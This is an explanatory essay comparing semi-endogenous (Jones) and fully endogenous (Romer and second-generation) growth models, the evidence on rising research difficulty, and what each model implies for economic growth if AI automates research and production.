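# Should AI growth forecasts use semi-endogenous (Jones) or fully endogenous (Romer) growth models?

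## Three models of growth from ideas, 1990 to 1999

Endogenous growth theory attributes the long-run rise of income per person to better technology, and better technology to the research that people and firms choose to do. Economists in the field disagree about whether a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate. Fully endogenous models imply that a constant population can sustain this growth, while in semi-endogenous models ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so research effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. Paul Romer published the best-known fully endogenous model in 1990, and Charles Jones answered it with a semi-endogenous one in 1995.

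The disagreement matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI could add a great deal of research effort, and the models predict very different amounts of growth from it.

### Levels and growth rates

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts US growth in income per person at around 2% a year over the past 150 years, which doubles income every 35 years. A reform has a level effect if it makes everyone, say, 10% richer than they would otherwise have been, but incomes then keep growing at 2%. It has a growth effect if it permanently changes the growth rate. If growth rose from 2% to 3%, people would be about 40% richer after 35 years than they would have been at 2%, and more than two and a half times as rich after a century, with the gap still widening.

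Level effects and growth effects are easy to confuse while they are happening. Jones (2002) explains that a change with only a level effect in the long run still raises the growth rate until the economy settles on its new, higher path.

A second computer helps a worker less than the first did. Where machines are a poor substitute for labour, growth in output per person eventually stops if capital accumulates but technology doesn't improve. Trammell and Korinek (2020) show this in their survey of the theory, *Economic growth under transformative AI*.

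Ideas avoid this because they are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Jones points out that equipping a million workers takes a million computers, but programmers have to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes it with one factory and 100 workers. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles the storage the firm produces each year, with no new design. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive instead, its output would triple. Doubling every input more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

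Increasing returns make it hard to pay for research, though. A firm that sold each drive for only what it cost to make another would have nothing left to pay the engineers. Romer solved this by giving each inventor a patent on a separate product, and with it a monopoly profit. This detail becomes important in the models of 1998.

### Romer's model

How fast do ideas arrive? All the models here answer with some version of one equation, the idea production function:

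growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, L is research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is. For simplicity, we assume income per person is proportional to A, so both grow at the same rate.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster technology grows when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the growth rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

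The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. It refers to proportional progress, which takes a moment to get used to. With β equal to 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, and that amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. With β between 0 and 1, past discoveries do help today's researchers, just not enough to keep the percentage constant. With β above 1, even the absolute amount falls, as it does for someone fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. (Many papers write this equation with φ, where φ = 1 − β.)

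Romer set λ to 1 and β to 0. The term in A drops out, and what remains is

growth rate of A = δ × L

so growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and a constant number of them sustains constant growth forever. An engineer today has no more years of schooling than a similar engineer had a century ago, in Romer's telling, but gets more done by drawing on a hundred years of solved design problems. With β at zero, this help grows exactly in step with technology. Romer actually measured research effort as human capital, meaning education and training, and denied that a large population was enough for growth by itself. Most later writers simplified this to a count of researchers.

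Romer acknowledged how much the result depends on the choice of exponent, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He chose β = 0 partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He wrote that whether they would eventually shrink was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve.

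Two other models of the time, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, also imply that more research means permanently faster growth. This is attractive for policy, because a subsidy that moves people into research raises the growth rate for good, and opening a country to trade can do the same. An awkward consequence is that the growth rate must keep rising if the number of researchers grows with the population. Economists call this dependence on size a scale effect.

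### Jones's objection

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, checked that prediction against historical data. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 onwards and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% after.

The number of scientists and engineers working in US research and development rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Meanwhile, growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used, the usual proxy for technology) showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. Under Romer's equation, a fivefold rise in researchers should have raised growth fivefold.

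The defences of the equation are weak. Growth rates are noisy, and Jones conceded that his statistics could not rule out a rise in US growth of up to 1.88 percentage points between the decades before 1929 and those after 1950. But that would only have doubled growth, which is less than the equation predicts. A single country may be the wrong unit, since ideas cross borders, but adding the four countries together does not help because research effort rose in all of them. Jones called the remaining defence "intellectually unpleasant" because it supposes that something else lowered productivity at exactly the exponential rate needed to cancel the extra research.

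His own proposal came in a companion article. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept the structure of Romer's model and dropped the assumption that β is zero. The consequence takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose technology grows at a constant rate. Then the right-hand side of the idea production function, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), must be constant too. L^λ is rising and A^(−β) is falling, so the two have to cancel: λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged,

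long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

The share of people who do research can rise for decades but cannot exceed 100%, so research effort eventually grows no faster than the population. Long-run growth is then λ/β times population growth.

The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, also determines how much extra research raises the level of technology. Solving the same equation for that level shows that, along a path of steady growth, A is proportional to L^(λ/β). So if research effort is permanently 1% higher, technology ends up λ/β percent higher. A research subsidy in this model therefore has a level effect. It makes people richer, perhaps a lot richer, but growth returns to its earlier rate once the economy has adjusted.

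Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, traces the result to papers by Edmund Phelps in 1966 and William Nordhaus in 1969. Nordhaus called it "peculiar." An unwelcome implication is that if the population stops growing, research continues to produce ideas, but growth is no longer exponential. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 3, an economy growing at 2% when its research effort stops rising would be growing at 0.5% fifty years later.

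### Products that multiply with people

Some economists thought Jones had given up too much. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) argued that Jones had removed the influence of scale on growth "only by purging all long-run growth from the model." Young wanted to keep β at zero and still explain why growth had not risen fivefold when research had.

He found his answer in the work of Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote about invention in the 1930s and noticed how often inventors solve the same problem in different ways. One book from 1901 listed 20 ways to guide a piston rod, a problem James Watt had solved with a linkage, and another book described 18 very different methods of contraception. A bigger market makes it worthwhile to develop more of these alternatives, and each one needs its own research to keep improving. Total research therefore rises without increasing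 research per product or making any one product improve faster.

Aghion and Howitt, Pietro Peretto, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson published models with the same basic mechanism at about the same time. They make up the second generation of fully endogenous models. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, boils them down to a small change in Romer's equation. Write B for the number of products. What drives growth is research effort per product:

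growth rate of A = δ × L / B

If the number of products rises in proportion to the population, then doubling the population, and the number of researchers with it, also doubles B and leaves L/B unchanged. This removes the scale effect on growth, and a constant population can still sustain constant growth. A larger economy still has a higher level of income, because people have more products to choose from and value the variety. For the same reason, steady population growth adds a constant amount to the growth rate.

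The effect of policy on growth depends on the model. In Jones's simplified version, moving a larger share of a given population into research raises L without raising B, which permanently raises growth, as in Romer's model. In Young's own model, a proportional subsidy to innovation attracts new products until they absorb all the extra research, so long-run growth doesn't change. *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects* (Dinopoulos and Thompson, 1998) extended Young's model to a growing population and overturned some of his main policy conclusions.

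### The exponent of exactly one

In the notation Jones used in 1995, new ideas per year are proportional to A raised to the power φ. Romer's equation sets φ to exactly 1 (that is, β to exactly 0), the only value that gives constant growth with a constant population. If φ is slightly below 1, growth fades unless research effort rises, and if it is slightly above 1, growth speeds up until the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Robert Solow, whose 1950s model is the starting point for most growth theory, was among those who found it hard to believe that φ would be exactly 1. Jones sees little intuition or evidence in favour of that value. Second-generation models need φ to be exactly 1 and also need the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly, the scale effect on growth returns. If it grows faster, research per product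 falls towards zero, and long-run growth again depends on population growth, as in Jones's model.

The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because every model of steady exponential growth contains an exact condition of this sort. Jakub Growiec therefore argues that having one is no reason to reject a model. Jones's model has one in its population equation, which he considers the least objectionable place for it because people reproduce in proportion to their number. He is right about reproduction, but he accepts that this does not guarantee that the population will keep growing.

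The other reason is that a small departure from the exact value takes a long time to have a noticeable effect. In an economy growing at 2% with a constant number of researchers, if β is 0.05 instead of zero, growth takes a thousand years to fall to 1%. If β is −0.05, the explosion is also a thousand years away. Romer made the same point in 1990, when he said that assumptions about the very distant future have little effect on the questions he wanted to answer. The evidence that β is well above zero is a more serious problem for his model than the requirement that β be exactly zero.

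In *Robust endogenous growth*, Peretto (2018) tries to answer the objection with a second-generation model in which production is more than linear in the factor that drives growth, yet growth settles at a constant rate. This happens across what he calls a "thick set of parameter values", not just at a single point. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, apply the idea to data from a panel of countries and find increasing aggregate returns to firms' knowledge, which would make growth explode in a simpler model.

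The economist Philip Trammell thinks this escapes the objection but creates another problem. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he points out that in Peretto's model, under most parameter values, growth would become explosive if the range of products were frozen and total research stayed constant. So the spread of products holds growth down in the model. He finds the same problem in nearly all second-generation models. They imply that a society could grow enormously faster by concentrating its research on fewer products, and that any country could have done so at any time. It is hard to believe that everyone has missed this. Young's model is the exception, because it has steeply diminishing returns to research on any single product.

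### A tenfold rise in research effort

The models predict very different outcomes for an economy growing at 2% a year after a one-time, permanent tenfold increase in its research effort.

In Romer's model growth is proportional to research effort, so it becomes 20% a year and stays there.

Setting λ = 1 and β = 3 in Jones's model gives returns to research of 1/3, roughly what Jones infers from aggregate US data. For the economy to have been growing at 2% before the jump, research effort must already have been rising by 6% a year, and the example assumes that this trend continues afterward. Growth again jumps to 20% at first, but each further advance is harder as technology improves, so growth falls to 6% after five years, about 4% after ten and 2.7% after twenty, and ends up back at 2%. Technology is then 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as high as it would otherwise have been. That gain is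 worth almost 40 years of ordinary growth, so a "one-time boost" can be large. In Romer's model, technology makes the same gain in under five years, and the gain keeps growing.

In a second-generation model, the number of products eventually rises tenfold as well. Research per product returns to its old level and long-run growth is still 2%, though people benefit from the greater variety to the extent that they value it. This result holds if the economy grows in proportion to the number of researchers, or if new products absorb the extra research, as in Young's model. If the number of products instead depends on a human population that has not changed, research per product stays ten times higher permanently, and the outcome is the same as in Romer's model. Adding AI researchers looks more like this case than like ordinary population growth, since they would not bring ten times as many customers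 with them.

The example also shows that the size of β matters more than whether the model is labeled semi-endogenous or fully endogenous. With β at 0.05 the model is semi-endogenous, so the tenfold rise in principle gives only a temporary boost to growth, but growth would still be about 11% a century later.

This is the source of the familiar claim that AI would bring a one-time boost if Jones is right and a lasting acceleration if Romer is. The claim assumes that AI adds to research effort only once, after which L grows as it did before. AI systems that can replace researchers would not fit that assumption, because people could keep buying more of them as the economy grew.

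## Evidence on whether ideas get harder to find, 1993 to today

Jones's 1995 test compared the total number of researchers with the growth of whole countries. Second-generation models can pass that test because, in them, extra researchers spread out over extra products. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb followed single products instead in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the usual source for estimates of β.

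### Chips, crops and the US economy

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that goes into it. In Romer's equation this ratio is δ, so it should never change. For the whole US economy, they measure research effort by dividing total spending on research and other intellectual property by the average wage of college-educated men, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

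The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a trend called Moore's law. Jones reports that each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end of that period as in the early 1970s. Density had doubled roughly 20 times, while research effort had doubled a little over four times. Since growth was steady, the rise in L^λ must have cancelled the fall in A^(−β). With λ set to 1, β is therefore about four divided by 20, or 0.2. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but slowly compared with how fast chips improved.

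In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has stayed level or fallen. That gives a β of about 3 and returns to research (λ/β) of about 1/3. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7. Bloom and colleagues also looked at cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual firms, and found β above zero essentially everywhere.

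The range of β, from 0.2 to 7, is wide enough to change what "semi-endogenous" means in practice. Jones considers an economy growing at 2% with a long-run rate of 1%, and calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway, to 1.5%. It takes 14 years if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2, the value for chip research. If all research were like chip research, Jones's model would behave much like Romer's for generations.

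### Falling ability

These estimates could be too pessimistic if the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the number of US researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force. This happened mainly because far more people went to college. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the newcomers would have lowered researchers' average ability.

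Dividing research spending by wages doesn't correct for a decline in researchers' average ability. The average wage falls too, so the calculation still gives the number of researchers, not their combined ability.

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. People who left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Pay also became more unequal among graduates, as one would expect if colleges were admitting a wider range of people. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model of education and career choices to these facts and estimate that average researcher ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. An appendix to a newer version of the paper (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) extends the period to 2021 and estimates a fall of 52.6%.

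That number depends on the assumption that the changing mix of people explains the whole rise in pay inequality among graduates. Other things could have contributed, so it is a rough estimate. The appendix has separate evidence from patents. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43% fewer citations than the 1980s cohort, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu accept that differences in experience could explain part of this gap.

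If technology grows at 1.5% a year and λ is 1, the correction raises their estimate of the returns to research from 0.58 to 1.08, a factor of 1.85. They start from 0.58 rather than Bloom and colleagues' 1/3 partly because they use their own count of researchers over a shorter period. Multiplying 1/3 by the same factor gives about 3/5, the figure that Trammell and Korinek credit to Ekerdt and Wu. The difference between 3/5 and 1.08 matters because they fall on either side of 1, an important threshold once machines do the research. Neither figure supports Romer's model much, though, since that model needs β to be zero and the correction only lowers it from 1.72 to 0.93.

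### Why the US grew faster than its population

With returns to research of 1/3, a population growing at 1% a year supports long-run growth of only a third of a percent. US income per person has grown at about 2%. Jones explains the difference by splitting up US growth since the 1950s:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
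| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Population growth supplies 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of growth, which Jones describes as around 20%. The other sources raise the level of income but can't sustain growth indefinitely. Schooling, for example, rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. But people can't spend their whole lives in school, and educational attainment has levelled off since the 1990s. Growth could slow a lot once these sources run out.

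The table shows how a semi-endogenous model can account for the past, but doesn't test it. Jones assumes returns to research of 1/3 and labour force growth of 1% a year, which together give the 0.3 points from population. He then attributes the rest of the growth from new ideas, about 0.7 points, to a rising share of workers in research. The 0.3 points for better use of talent is also a rough guess, based on a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans.

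Jones's explanation also relies on a coincidence, because several temporary sources of growth had to add up to a steady 2% for decades. This coincidence is milder than the one he criticised defenders of Romer's model for relying on.

### New products for old

Second-generation models set β to zero for each product, and Bloom and colleagues studied single products partly to test this. They found β above zero in nearly every case, which seems to contradict the models. Philip Trammell describes a reply from Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2025) in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. They argue that research on any one product may keep getting harder, but entrepreneurs can then replace it with a new product that still has room for improvement. Decades of data on a single product, such as corn yields, would show the rising difficulty but not the replacement.

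Trammell accepts that this is possible, though his own best guess is that harder ideas explain most of the fall in research productivity.

The reply is less convincing for the economy as a whole. If the number of products grew in line with population, research per product should still have risen, because the share of the workforce in research more than doubled between 1960 and 2017 by Ekerdt and Wu's count. Growth did not rise with it. The reply can account for this only if the number of products kept up with the number of researchers, as in Young's model. Settling the matter would take long-run data on the number of products and the research devoted to each, which are much harder to collect than data on crop yields.

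Research productivity may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. Trammell mentions the entrepreneur Patrick Collison's suggestion that red tape and cultural changes are responsible, and a model by Elias Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos in which rent-seeking (effort spent capturing existing wealth) offsets the growth in research capacity. If explanations like these are right, the estimates above are too high for β.

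### One ratio, many possible futures

All these values of β come from setting λ to 1. The data don't justify that choice, because they determine only the ratio between β and λ.

Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues' estimate cannot show whether λ and β are both high or both very low. Suppose research effort has grown by 6% a year and technology by 2%. Steady growth requires λ × 6% to equal β × 2%, so λ/β is 1/3. This holds if λ is 1 and β is 3, but also if λ is 0.01 and β is 0.03, and both pairs produce exactly the same history.

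The pairs give very different results if research effort suddenly jumps tenfold, as in the earlier example. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth at first rises to 20%, and after 20 years technology is 94% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.3, growth at first rises only to 2.5%, and the gain after 20 years is 10%. The eventual gain is the same for both pairs, but reaching it takes centuries with the lower values.

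If both numbers are zero, extra researchers have no effect on growth. Trammell and Korinek note that some fully endogenous theories effectively assume this, at least once research effort is large. One possible reason is that many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. Trammell gives the example of an assembly line. Perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the line's efficiency in five minutes.

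A sudden change in research effort would help economists tell these cases apart, but national research effort has mostly grown smoothly. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for AI forecasts because AI could cause a sudden jump in research effort.

### If both mechanisms operate

Both theories could be partly right. *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?* (Cozzi 2023) studies an economy in which growth depends on both Jones's term, L^λ × A^(−β), and a term based on the share of the workforce in research, as in second-generation models. The paper doesn't specify how the two terms combine, only that strengthening either one raises growth.

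His main result is that if growth is impossible without Jones's mechanism, an economy that settles into steady growth must grow at λ/β times the rate of population growth, however strong the other mechanism is. In steady growth, the share of workers in research is constant, so Jones's term must be constant too, which happens only if technology grows at exactly Jones's rate. If the population stops growing, Jones's term shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. Adding a third, unknown source of growth doesn't change the result.

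The answer changes if the fully endogenous mechanism can sustain growth alone, because it then determines the long-run growth rate whenever population growth is slow enough. For example, if it can produce 1% growth alone and λ/β is 1/3, it sets the long-run rate whenever the population grows by no more than 3% a year. World population is growing by less than 1% a year.

Research productivity falls in both cases, so Bloom and colleagues' evidence cannot distinguish between them. Cozzi offers a different criterion, under which Jones's mechanism is indispensable if fewer researchers always produce fewer ideas at a given level of technology. This criterion assumes most of what is in dispute. In a second-generation model, halving the population and the number of researchers together leaves growth unchanged, a prediction nobody can test by experiment on the world economy.

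### Ten thousand years of growth

Cozzi takes population growth as given. But for most of history, population depended on technology, because better farming fed more people. In Michael Kremer's model (*Population Growth and Technological Change*, 1993), more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. Income per person stays near subsistence, and population grows faster the larger it gets. Kremer found that pattern in estimates of world population going back to one million BC.

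He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. By about 1500, the regions that had started with more land and people also had more advanced technology, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

The loop ended when people in richer countries began having fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved. In 1960, just before the peak, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

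In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks. His central estimate has output reaching infinity in 2047, though he did not believe this would literally happen. The curve also fits recent decades badly because it implies accelerating growth, whereas the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the 1960s.

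The older data are a bigger problem. Figures for world output in 5000 BC are mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that such data are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. In 2000, Robin Hanson fitted a different pattern, in which output grew at a roughly constant rate within each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras, with fairly abrupt jumps in the rate between them. That pattern does not imply infinite output at any date, but it allows for another jump.

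Even if Kremer and Roodman are right about the acceleration, it doesn't settle the argument between Romer and Jones. Suppose population, and research effort with it, is proportional to A^m, where m measures how many more people a better technology can feed. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(mλ − β)

Growth accelerates whenever mλ is greater than β. This is always true in Romer's model, where β is zero. In Jones's model, with λ at 1 and β at 3, it is true if m is above 3. Growth can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough in response.

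Second-generation models don't explain this history as easily, because in these models a larger population spreads its efforts over more products. But they describe firms developing products for profit, and it isn't clear that they should apply to early farmers.

The loop in Kremer's model depends on research effort being accumulable, meaning that people can expand it by investing output. For thousands of years, extra food supported more people, some of whom had new ideas. Today extra output mostly doesn't lead to more births, but it can still pay for more machines.

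## What each model predicts when AI does the research

Machines have long been taking over parts of research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give examples from their own work, such as typing papers, getting material from libraries and solving mathematical problems. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago, which lets them use past growth as a guide to AI's effects.

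### Automating some of the research

Research in their model consists of many tasks, some of which machines can do. The tasks are weak links, meaning that doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another, so the slowest-improving tasks limit how much research gets done. William Baumol described this effect for whole economies in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services that were harder to improve took up more of it. For example, computers became about 100 billion times faster between the 1940s and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

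Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks and automation then stops. Human researchers can concentrate on the other half. If machines are plentiful and research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, this has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. The two models differ in the usual way in this case. In Romer's model, where β is zero, growth permanently doubles, say from 2% to 4%. In Jones's model, with returns to research (λ/β) of 1/3, technology eventually ends up 26% higher than it would have been, and growth returns to its earlier rate.

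It breaks down if automation continues. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as steady growth in their number. Long-run growth in Jones's model becomes

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × (growth rate of researchers + growth in effective research per person from automation)

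This can sustain growth even with a constant population. In Romer's model, the same process makes the growth rate rise without limit.

However, the formula assumes there are always enough machines for the automated tasks, which Aghion and colleagues say is true if, for example, β is below 1. If β is 3, as the aggregate US data suggest, machines run short because people pay for them out of output, which grows too slowly. Trammell and Korinek show that technology then grows at the slower of two rates, one set by the supply of human research and the other by the supply of machines. With a constant population and no other improvement in the machines, the rate set by the supply of machines is eventually zero.

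Aghion and colleagues also describe several ways growth could keep accelerating. If machines produce all goods and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. If machines do all the research, output can become infinite in finite time. A self-improving AI could become extremely intelligent very quickly, but total output would explode only if that intelligence also sped up progress in physical tasks.

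Output can become infinite without complete automation if tasks are easier to substitute for one another than in the weak-link case. For example, if machines account for half of production and half of research, a β of 1/2 is low enough for this to happen. If β is 3 and λ is 1, and machines have equal shares of production and research, each share would have to exceed three quarters. A larger share of production would allow a smaller share of research. Trammell and Korinek later corrected the proof of this result.

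Aghion and colleagues consider weak links the more natural assumption, partly because very easy substitution would make growth explode without any further automation. That is a good reason to assume weak links when explaining past growth. Trammell and Korinek object that economists have neglected explosive cases mainly because they habitually study only models with steady growth, and AI might change how easily machines can replace people.

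### Labour that people can buy

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) starts from the loop between ideas, output and population that Kremer and Roodman studied. Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating after about 1880 because birth rates fell in richer countries, so extra output no longer led to more workers. If AI could do any job, it would restore that link, since people could invest output in more AI workers.

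A rival explanation is that the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster in the 20th century. Davidson tested this with several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had still risen with output, even with research as difficult as it actually was. This supports his explanation, but the models he used are of the kind in dispute.

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that growth in the human population is the ultimate cause of the recent steady growth in income, as in semi-endogenous models. His main reason is that most fully endogenous models require a parameter to have an exact value. Peretto's model avoids this, but Davidson finds it implausible because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, while many real markets have become more concentrated. He expects population growth to slow, so he also expects income growth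 to slow unless AI prevents it.

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. To get his estimate, he multiplies a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. The first probability is out of date because it relies on AI forecasts from 2021 and earlier. The second reflects his uncertainty about bottlenecks such as regulation, slow physical experiments and jobs that people want other people to do.

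### Replacing every researcher

Davidson's feedback loop includes machines that produce goods as well as ideas. What happens if they only do the research? Trammell and Korinek work this out in a few lines. If producing goods still takes people, total output is proportional to A × L, where L is now the population. If people invest a constant share of output, the stock of machines, K, eventually grows in line with output. Putting machines in place of researchers in the idea production function gives

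growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × K^λ = constant × A^(λ−β) × L^λ

Better technology now pays for more research, which is why λ appears in the exponent on A. Ideas still get harder to find, which is why β is there too. If β is larger than λ, the difficulty wins and growth fades unless the population grows. Steady growth then requires (β − λ) times the growth rate of technology to equal λ times population growth, so

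long-run growth rate of A = λ/(β − λ) × population growth

With λ at 1 and β at 3, automating all research raises technology's long-run growth rate only from 1/3 to 1/2 of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

Growth could still rise sharply during the transition. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of that stock has doubled about every ten months for six years. If research effort kept doubling at that pace, then with returns to research of 1/3, technology growth would rise towards 30% a year. Computing can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever, but spending on information-processing equipment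 is less than 2% of US GDP, so it has plenty of room to rise.

If λ is larger than β, the feedback is strong enough to make growth hyperbolic. The threshold for returns to research, λ/β, is therefore 1. Of the two figures from Ekerdt and Wu's correction, 3/5 is below this and 1.08 is above it. The ratio is about 5 for computer chips, and some estimates for software are also above 1.

An economy just above the threshold could still take decades or centuries to reach infinite output. With λ at 1 and β at 0.93, which gives the 1.08, an economy growing at 2% would take about 700 years. If automation first raised growth to 20%, it would take about 70 years.

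The threshold is lower if capital also helps produce goods. Suppose capital earns a share α of output, so that output is proportional to A × K^α for a given population. Since K grows with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and the growth rate of technology becomes proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β). Growth is hyperbolic if

λ/β > 1 − α

With α at 1/3, returns to research have to be above 2/3. In this version A is total factor productivity, which Bloom and colleagues also measured, so 2/3 is probably the fairer threshold for their estimate. Their 1/3 is still well below that, while 3/5 is only slightly below.

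These estimates come mostly from human research, and AI could have different values of λ and β. Each extra human researcher is a separate brain that exchanges information slowly with others, but extra computing power can also go into larger AI systems, which might raise λ. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI could master more existing knowledge than any person can, so β might be lower if progress slows because there is too much to learn. If progress instead slows because people have already found the best ideas, AI faces the same problem. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information from people using new products, in which case huge numbers of virtual researchers would eventually have too little information to work with.

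### Machines that also produce the goods

The stage in which only research is automated may be temporary, because faster research would help people develop machines that can do other work too. Once machines can do everything, they can build more machines, and output is roughly proportional to A × K. This corresponds to an α of 1, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and any positive returns to research give hyperbolic growth.

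This is true even when β is 3. The growth rate of the machine stock is proportional to the level of technology, A, because better machines build new ones faster. As the stock grows, it does more research and A rises. A doubles each time the stock grows between eightfold and sixteenfold, and that doubles the stock's growth rate. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but research effort grows fast enough to make up for it.

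Natural resources could slow this down. They earn less than 5% of income today, and if that share stayed constant, α could rise to 0.95. Returns to research would then only have to exceed 0.05. A resource that nothing could replace would be a bigger problem, since output could grow only as fast as people or machines learned to use it more efficiently. If β is above λ, growth would eventually slow even with full automation. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off and expect a substantial period of acceleration first. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

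### Limits in fully endogenous models

In Romer's model, automating research is enough to cause hyperbolic growth, because β is zero and λ is therefore always larger than β. But economists designed second-generation models to explain why growth didn't rise with the number of researchers. In those models, whatever stopped human researchers from speeding up growth might also stop AI.

Research may have a maximum speed if experiments have to be run one after another. λ would then fall towards zero once research effort was large enough. If the maximum were 3% a year, AI could raise technology growth from 2% to 3%, but further AI researchers would add almost nothing. Faster computers might raise the maximum as technology improved, but Trammell and Korinek say economists can only speculate about how much.

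Short-lived profits could also limit research. An inventor typically earns monopoly profits until someone else invents something better. If that took only a week, few firms would recover their costs, so firms would invest less in research until innovation slowed. Many models of this kind already assume that capital does all the research, so replacing people with machines changes nothing in them. In another version by Aghion and colleagues, machines do the first step of an innovation and people do the second. Speeding up the first step shortens the monopoly that rewards the second, which can reduce growth.

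The limit on profits seems weaker than a limit on the speed of research, because it affects what private firms choose to do, and governments could pay for research directly.

Even if technology can only improve at a constant rate, automating production still makes growth accelerate. Output is again roughly proportional to A × K, and the growth rate of machines is proportional to A. If A rises by 2% a year, the growth rate of output also rises by about 2% a year, for example from 10% to 10.2%. This is called double-exponential growth. An economy growing at 10% a year when automation was complete would be growing at 20% after 35 years and 40% after 70. Output would never become infinite at a finite date, but its growth rate would pass Davidson's 30% threshold within a lifetime.

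Jones's model gives hyperbolic growth under full automation, while a fully endogenous model with a maximum research speed gives slower growth, which reverses the usual ranking of the two theories.

### The cost of too many products

Trammell objects that nearly all second-generation models imply enormous gains from concentrating research on fewer products, and this problem also affects their predictions for AI. People would lose variety, but in these models a large enough quantity of the old products makes up for it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as making everyone about 100 times richer.

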